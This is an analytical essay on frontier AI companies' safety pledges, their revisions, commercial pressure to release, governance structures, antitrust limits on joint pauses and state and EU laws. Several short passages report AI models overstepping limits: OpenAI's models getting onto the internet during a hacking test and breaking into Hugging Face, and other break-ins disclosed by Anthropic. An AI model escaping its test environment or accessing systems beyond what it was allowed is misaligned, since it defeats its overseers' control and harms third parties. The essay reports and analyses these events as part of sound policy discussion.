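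Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the winter edition to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the boundary. The reviewers' comments on revisions are more informative. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute reports that the reviewers also flagged a turn towards military work at companies that had once banned such uses of their models. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so its choice of indicators should be read critically, but readers can check these findings against the companies' old and new policies.

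eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Events soon illustrated this. OpenAI led the index in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Axios covered the results on 7 July 2026, and a day later OpenAI's models got onto the internet during one of the company's own hacking tests. The index was not wrong, since OpenAI did run many tests and describe them well. But ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and no outsider could have graded the isolation of a test environment that only OpenAI's staff could see.

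### Promises kept, late and disputed

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over four years. It set up a team for this under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not one team.

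That answer is difficult to test because OpenAI has not published how it spent the computing power. OpenAI also pledged less than many people assumed, because the pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not of whatever it acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power has tripled every year since then, the whole pledge would be less than 1% of what the company has in 2026. OpenAI may therefore have kept the promise as written by now, but it plainly did not give the alignment team what the team's leaders had expected.

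Late safety reports are easier to establish, since anyone can compare a model's release date with its report's date. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, brief safety document about three weeks later. It said the early release was experimental. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google that August of breaking its Seoul commitments, the company replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had examined the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own classification of their models. Google's "experimental" label is the weaker defense, because people could already use the model.

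After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported several failures to follow it. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin. Anthropic had also replaced one set of tests without updating the policy, although the wording arguably required an update. It judged that none of this had created much risk, which seems right. Its remedies are more debatable. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody yet knew how to calculate one reliably. Both changes have a sensible technical reason, but each relaxed a requirement that Anthropic had missed.

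Anthropic has kept other promises in full. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report such weaknesses. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that had run from April to September, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It has also produced the risk reports it promised. The *Risk Report* from August 2026 includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

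Each of these kept promises had a date or schedule and a product Anthropic could show at the end, and none required it to give up a model or a sale. Anthropic graded its own work on the filters, although others can question the result because it published the method. The record is therefore good evidence that Anthropic delivers safety work it has planned, but weak evidence of what it would do if a promise threatened its market position.

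### When a revision is justified

The main defence of so much revision is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write rules for 2026, and there is a lot of truth in that. If a policy required a company to keep testing its models with questions they could all answer, the company would learn nothing from the tests. Companies would also be less willing to make specific promises if they could never change them. And some of Anthropic's revisions made its policy stronger. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the policy requires it to consult, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

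But new knowledge does not explain every change. Only one of the reasons Anthropic gave in February, the ambiguity of its tests, is new knowledge about the danger, and a company that can no longer rule out a risk has, if anything, a reason to be more careful. The other reasons concern politics and cost. Anthropic says it recognized when it wrote the original policy that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company, and hoped that governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. When that help did not come, Anthropic withdrew the promise instead of keeping open the possibility that it would have to stop.

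It was still better for Anthropic to withdraw the promise openly than to leave it in place with no intention of honouring it. Governments now know that they cannot count on Anthropic to stop by itself, and can plan accordingly. But anyone who watched it withdraw an older and larger promise has less reason to trust its newer ones, such as the 14-day wait.

A company could limit that drawback by strengthening safeguards at once but delaying any weakening. For example, it could give 90 days' notice before relaxing a safeguard and keep the old rule for any model already in training. Anthropic has moved slightly in the other direction. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to publish a new policy before the changes took effect, but version 3.0 lets it publish on the same day. It did so in February, so the commitment to pause had already ended by the time employees, customers and officials could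 read about the change.

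## Commercial pressure to build and release

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Stopping alone also costs money, and the latest financial accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough estimate of how much. They also suggest which of the two can better afford to wait.

### What the two companies earn and owe

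*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares the two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026. The table also includes their most recent fundraising.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |
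| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Latest fundraising | $11 billion, the first part of a larger round | $81 billion, from its November share sale |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The difference in margins is much larger. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock market listing until 2027. The $11 billion it has received so far would cover about one more quarter of losses at this rate.

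Financial pressure has probably already changed OpenAI's position on advertising. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that Altman called ads in ChatGPT a "last resort" before the company introduced them in February. By August, ads were earning about $1 billion a year, enough to cover roughly eight days of the third-quarter loss.

Anthropic's finances are much stronger. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it later fell into loss mainly because it bought computing power at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value along with the company. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit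 at the end of September, before its initial public offering, which ABC News describes as the largest on record.

However, Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can easily survive a slow quarter, but it needs continued growth to pay for these commitments, and its quarterly growth has already fallen from 144% to 47%. To keep growing, Anthropic needs better models to sell, and so does OpenAI, which depends on investors to cover its losses.

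### What each kind of delay costs

Holding back a finished model is the most obvious sacrifice, since the company has paid to train it but can't yet sell it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has recently done this. If the company's closest rival is three months behind, a new model is the best on the market for about 13 weeks, and a six-week delay cuts that to seven. Once that lead ends, the company has to compete more on price, and prices are already falling. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

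Delaying internal use does not reduce sales at first, but it hurts the company commercially when its next model arrives some days or weeks later than it otherwise would have.

A pretraining delay postpones a product that doesn't exist yet, so its cost is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a six-week delay had moved Anthropic's whole growth curve six weeks later. With growth of 47% in a 13-week quarter, its third-quarter revenue in billions of dollars would have been

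17 / 1.47^(6/13) ≈ 14.2,

or about $2.8 billion less than it was. The true cost is probably lower, because existing models would have gone on winning customers in the meantime. It could be higher if customers left for a rival and never came back. Even so, $2.8 billion is about 2% of the money Anthropic had available in September. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a shortfall of about $1.7 billion, which it would have to find on top of a $10.9 billion loss.

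How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. If all the American developers waited six weeks together, none would fall behind the others. They would lose some of their lead over Chinese developers, but Amodei puts that lead at up to six to twelve months, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

### Why both companies rush in a simple example

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model and must decide whether to wait for better safeguards or rush it out. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything the companies care about, including profit and safety. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

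| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, since both would rather everyone waited than everyone rushed.

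An agreement to wait would help only if each company could trust the other to keep it, and antitrust law may make it risky to reach one. The alternative is to change the payoffs. A company gains 1 by rushing instead of waiting, whatever the other does, so a reward for waiting makes it the better choice only if the reward is more than 1. With a reward of 1.5, for example, if B waits, A gets 4.5 by waiting and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2.5 by waiting and 2 by rushing. A penalty of 1.5 for rushing has the same effect, but a reward of 0.5 is too small to make waiting the better choice.

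Both companies also need to receive the reward. If only A receives it, A waits and gets 2.5 while B rushes and gets 4. A has no reason to change its choice, but the public still faces the risk from B's rushed model.

### Whether rivals copy the careful company

Amodei thinks such rewards already exist. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and let market forces push other companies into adopting them. Amodei writes in the November essay that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He claims only that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect.

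The example shows why recruits could be so effective. A researcher who chooses the careful company is a gain for it and a loss for its rival. Suppose that whenever one company waits and the other rushes, recruits and customers worth 1.5 move from the one that rushes to the one that waits:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A rushes | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Now each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait, and because neither stands out as safer, neither loses recruits or customers to the other. The prospect of losing them is enough to keep both waiting. Amodei's argument is therefore logically valid, but it holds only if the recruits and customers at stake are worth more than the head start from rushing, and if they can see which company waited.

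This suggests that visible practices that are easy to adopt should spread easily, while burdensome or hidden ones should not. The record so far fits this fairly well. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and other companies followed. Governments had also asked for such frameworks at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. The burdensome part of Anthropic's original framework was the promise to pause, and companies including Anthropic have since weakened their commitments to do so.

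Evidence about recruits from outside Anthropic is limited. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The figure does not show why they moved. Some may have cared about safety, while others may have wanted shares in a faster-growing company.

Revenue figures for the third quarter of 2026 show little sign that many customers were choosing their AI supplier on safety grounds. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which was very bad publicity on safety. Its revenue still grew by almost 50% that quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's renewed momentum to competitive new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly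 with its rivals'. The evidence is imperfect because Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own that quarter, and OpenAI might have grown even faster without the incident.

They might react more strongly to a failure that hurt them directly. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, lists damage to business customers' trust and slower deployments among the ways a misbehaving model could hurt investors. To an investor, then, a delay is one of the harms of unsafe models and not obviously something to reward.

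Anthropic was meant to benefit from the support of people who care most about safety, but Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its listing. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and the speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. This supports Amodei's premise that such people act on what a company does, but it also means that Anthropic cannot count on keeping them.

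Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Every model Anthropic releases to stay in front gives its rivals more to lose by waiting. The Race to the Top reduces the danger only if the safety practices it spreads outweigh that extra pressure, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Why the rise in Anthropic's shares proves little

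Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, and closed at $106.45. Investors may have rewarded the company for waiting, though the timing alone does not show this. If they did, that would strongly support the Race to the Top, because investors are the group most people expect to punish a delay.

But the shares had been trading for only six days before that, and their price had been volatile. Anthropic sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and then fell as low as $73.85. They were already recovering before the essay appeared. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) cites a CNBC report that they had also gained more than 10% in the previous session, when investors had no delay to react to.

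Over the weekend, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company did not confirm them and some experts dismissed them, but they could have moved the share price even if they were false. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that, in the same week, an analyst at the investment bank Baird began covering the company and recommended its shares. *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026), a German article, looks for the causes of a 56% rise over six days, only one of which was the day of the announcement. By 3 December the shares had passed $123, amid further news about cryptography (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)).

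Investors may already have known about the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on 19 November that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus for share buyers. Anthropic wrote that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This is probably the same delay, though the prospectus gives a shorter minimum and only one of the two reasons. If so, the news for investors on 30 November was mostly Amodei's plans for legislation and the transfer of staff to safety work.

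The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so a gain of $14.57 on each added almost $250 billion to its value. A six-week delay would cost $2.8 billion a quarter or less, by the estimate above, which is too small to detect in a $250 billion movement whether investors liked the delay or not.

Investors could also have bought shares only because a company that needs stronger security before training its next model may expect that model to be extremely capable. Separating these explanations would require comparing many delay announcements from several companies, after subtracting the movement of similar shares on the same days. The rise on 30 November shows at most that a company can announce a delay without causing its share price to collapse.

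### Charges of self-interest

Critics make several charges against companies that warn about AI while building it. One is that the companies want to write their own rules. Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks Amodei's concern is probably genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

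Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic staff beside them earn for similar work, he expects them eventually to apply for jobs there, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to be polite. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The comparison is only partly fair, because Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, whereas METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's pace. But even when an evaluator's organization takes no fee, the evaluator may still want a job at the company. A rule barring evaluators from working for a company for two years after evaluating it would help, as long as someone enforced it.

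Amodei's November essay answers some of this by calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, which would not be self-regulation. Karpf could still object that the head of an AI company drafted the outline. Karpf would prefer that governments make more use of their existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

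Unlike Karpf, who fears that the industry will escape strict regulation, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, fears that Anthropic will get the regulation it wants. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent its regulator to its interests. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025.

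The worry is that rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If complying with a law costs $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend all of its revenue. The usual response is to exempt small companies. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The November proposals also concern frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train.

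Sacks's charge is more convincing when applied to competition among the large companies. A rule that slows them all equally tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader. But Amodei's proposed waiting period would most set back the company whose new model speeds up research the most, which may well be Anthropic. Self-interest is a good reason to read his proposals closely, but whether a 60-day wait would make AI safer is a separate question.

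A third suspicion is that the warnings are marketing, because a product that frightens its maker sounds powerful. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic called for the option of a worldwide slowdown in June 2026, days after filing confidentially for its share sale. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine and gave a slowdown "zero chance". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were joining a "hype train". OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some training, but there has been no industry-wide slowdown.

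The prospectus offers a test of the marketing theory because it was the document that mattered most for selling shares. If frightening claims attract investors, Anthropic should have emphasized them there. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first version, found that the company played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal business. This counts against the idea that the warnings exist to attract investors, but it also suggests that the company changes its emphasis to suit its audience. Later versions of the filing contained more on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

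On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

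Amodei's essay, published twelve days later, denies that the Race to the Top is a contest to reach powerful AI before less careful developers do. The prospectus makes that harder to accept. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei could answer that he opposes only *full* self-improvement. The distinction is real, but a company that expects to lose unless it gets close to full self-improvement has a strong reason to keep redefining what counts as full.

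Mowshowitz also concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but the delay it disclosed in November contradicts that, at least for six weeks. "Not a safe AI company" is an absolute judgment, so Anthropic could still be safer than its competitors, as its place at the top of the AI Safety Index suggests. Criticism of this kind changes the rewards in the example. It usefully increases the penalty for breaking a promise, but if the public hears mainly that the most careful company is unsafe, the others have less to gain by becoming like it.

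### What company structure can do

Companies can distribute votes and duties in ways that protect a decision to wait. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out directors who give up too much profit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have limited that power in different ways.

| Company | Who can outvote ordinary investors | Legal duty beyond profit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its seven founders on most questions; a trust picks most directors | Yes, as a public benefit corporation |
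| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors | Yes, as a public benefit corporation |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | No |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives directors a good defence if investors sue over an expensive delay. But it doesn't oblige them to delay anything, because balancing leaves them a lot of discretion. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thinks a release is reckless cannot. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported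 in 2025 that xAI had quietly done so the year before.

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. It elects and can remove a majority of the directors, but it cannot stop a release itself. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To block a model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model could easily launch before they succeeded. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that its members seem better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety.

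A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Investors therefore cannot force the company to move faster, though they can sell their shares if they dislike a delay.

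Selling shares still creates some commercial pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. It also affects the founders, who each hold about 240 million ordinary shares. The rise in the share price on 30 November added about $3.5 billion to each founder's wealth on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the personal motive, but people who plan to give money away may also want more to give.

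OpenAI's structure gives a safety body more direct power, on paper. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards and halt a release, including one that the company's own thresholds would allow. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company at the time, so its wealth depends partly on OpenAI's sales. The committee could also face the same resistance from staff and investors that undid Altman's dismissal in 2023.

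The founders of Meta and SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, each hold most of the votes at their company. This is the simplest protection against impatient investors, because either founder could hold back a model for a year without losing control. But it gives the public no protection against the founder, since no shareholder or trustee could outvote Musk if he decided to rush out a model to catch up with Anthropic.

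No public record shows that Anthropic's Trust, OpenAI's foundation or a founder's votes have ever stopped a release. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2026 delays were management decisions. A committee may have privately asked for one of them, but neither company has said so.

The clearest case of someone overruling a developer came from the government. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, notes that a federal order suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models on 12 June. The commentary distinguishes this order, which withdrew models Anthropic had already built, from a pause imposed by a company's own governance, which would apply before a release and to building the next model.

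## Turning company promises into joint agreements and law

Anthropic asked for a way to slow or stop the whole industry if necessary. Eight days later, in June 2026, a federal order suspended two of its models. By September, the heads of four leading American developers had publicly agreed that they should slow down together. They have not yet agreed on how much, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may promise one another. Meanwhile, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made some of the companies' existing promises enforceable.

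### Proposals to slow down together

On 4 June, Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, that it wanted the world to "have the option" to pause. It expected that it would slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) described the essay as urging an industrywide pause, but the offer had conditions, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

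Those conditions meant that Anthropic did not have to do anything until someone had built a verification system. They are still reasonable. Favaro and Clark argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause in training without such conditions, and no developer paused. As in the payoff example, each company gains by rushing even though all would be better off if they all waited.

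OpenAI answered that democratic governments should set the pace. Its June blueprint for a federal framework relied on mandatory evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, before each release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI had enough people to test three models a month and five arrived, developers could release two without a finished evaluation.

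OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules. In June, Altman urged lawmakers to fund testing and reject a system of approvals before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September, after the Hugging Face incident, the company was asking for "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, which is much closer to the approvals Altman had opposed in June.

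Employees had also asked governments for help. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They left open whether anyone should slow down yet.

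Amodei went further on 12 September and argued that developers should slow down now. The second step of the September plan was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

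Of these replies, only Altman's came with a commitment. He said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Nobody named a rate of progress, a limit on computing power or a date. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means", and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version of pacing if its supporters do not work out a better one. This is a fair criticism of the September exchange, in which the four men could agree quickly because the proposal was still vague.

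### What competitors may lawfully agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the motive, without considering whether lower output would benefit the public. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

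The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it, and the other developers then stop work on similar models until the problem is solved.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
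- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses, they have a better defence than under a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court may condemn it without considering the reasons.

A binding commitment, a duty to notify the other companies and a penalty for cheating would make a pause credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an illegal agreement.

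Good intentions may not do much to protect companies from antitrust liability when they make safety agreements with each other. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. I expect few general counsels to rely on that, since a company that loses such a case pays three times the damages.

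Competitors can still cooperate in many ways. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources, all of which are easier to defend than an agreement to limit output. Several developers already share information about threats and weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers are also allowed to lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition.

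Amodei wanted more certainty than this, and in September he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*).

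Both positions are reasonable because they concern different activities. Developers can compare safety tests without a waiver, but they would take a serious risk by agreeing on how fast to train.

It is also unclear how much a waiver from the administration would protect them. In 2020, the Justice Department told medical suppliers that it would not challenge their cooperation during the pandemic. Such an assurance covers only the department's own plans, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Only Congress could grant full protection, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to it. An American waiver would have no force in Europe, and Constantin notes that the companies have nobody there to ask for one.

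On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, which would reduce the value of a subscription. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, asking for regulation or seeking an exemption. On this theory, Anthropic's six-week delay was lawful but would have been illegal if Anthropic had arranged it with OpenAI.

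The case is weakest on whether the companies agreed to anything. Musk endorsed an opinion when he said "Dario is right," and the companies have not announced any joint limit. The subscribers would also have to show that a deal gave them worse models or delayed them. Lehane's remark gives them a reason to ask what the companies discussed in those weeks. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because lawyers will advise the companies to say less to one another.

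Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that specifies when developers must stop. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. A more modest proposal in Lawfare would have the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would help with joint testing, but the legality of a joint pause would remain uncertain.

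### Promises that the law already enforces

The existing laws in the table below mostly require companies to write down their safety practices and report serious incidents. The American laws also require the largest developers to follow the practices they wrote down. None of these laws limits how fast developers may advance their AI.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
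|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar | Models that may pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk; the EU's AI Office gets fuller versions |
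| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What counts as a breach | Failing to publish or report, misleading the public, or not following its own framework | Similar | Failing the Act's duties; the Code is one way to meet them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

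The most important rule in California's SB 53 is that a large developer must comply with its own published framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company adds it to that framework. If Anthropic added its 14-day wait, using a new model for capabilities research on the ninth day would be a violation. As long as the wait appears only in an essay, the state would probably have to rely on the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk to act against the same conduct.

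SB 53 is useful because it prevents a company from quietly ignoring the promises in its framework, but the company can still change or withdraw them without anyone's permission. It only has to publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law would have allowed Anthropic's February rewrite, for example, as long as the company explained it.

Vague wording also makes enforcement difficult. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with "High" hacking ability, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards were needed only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The two sides disagreed about what a sentence in OpenAI's framework meant. A state that wants to enforce company promises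 has to start from documents the companies drafted.

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more to it than the fine. In the EU, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion, which would be significant even for Anthropic. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, which is voluntary, but it must still meet the duties in the Act.

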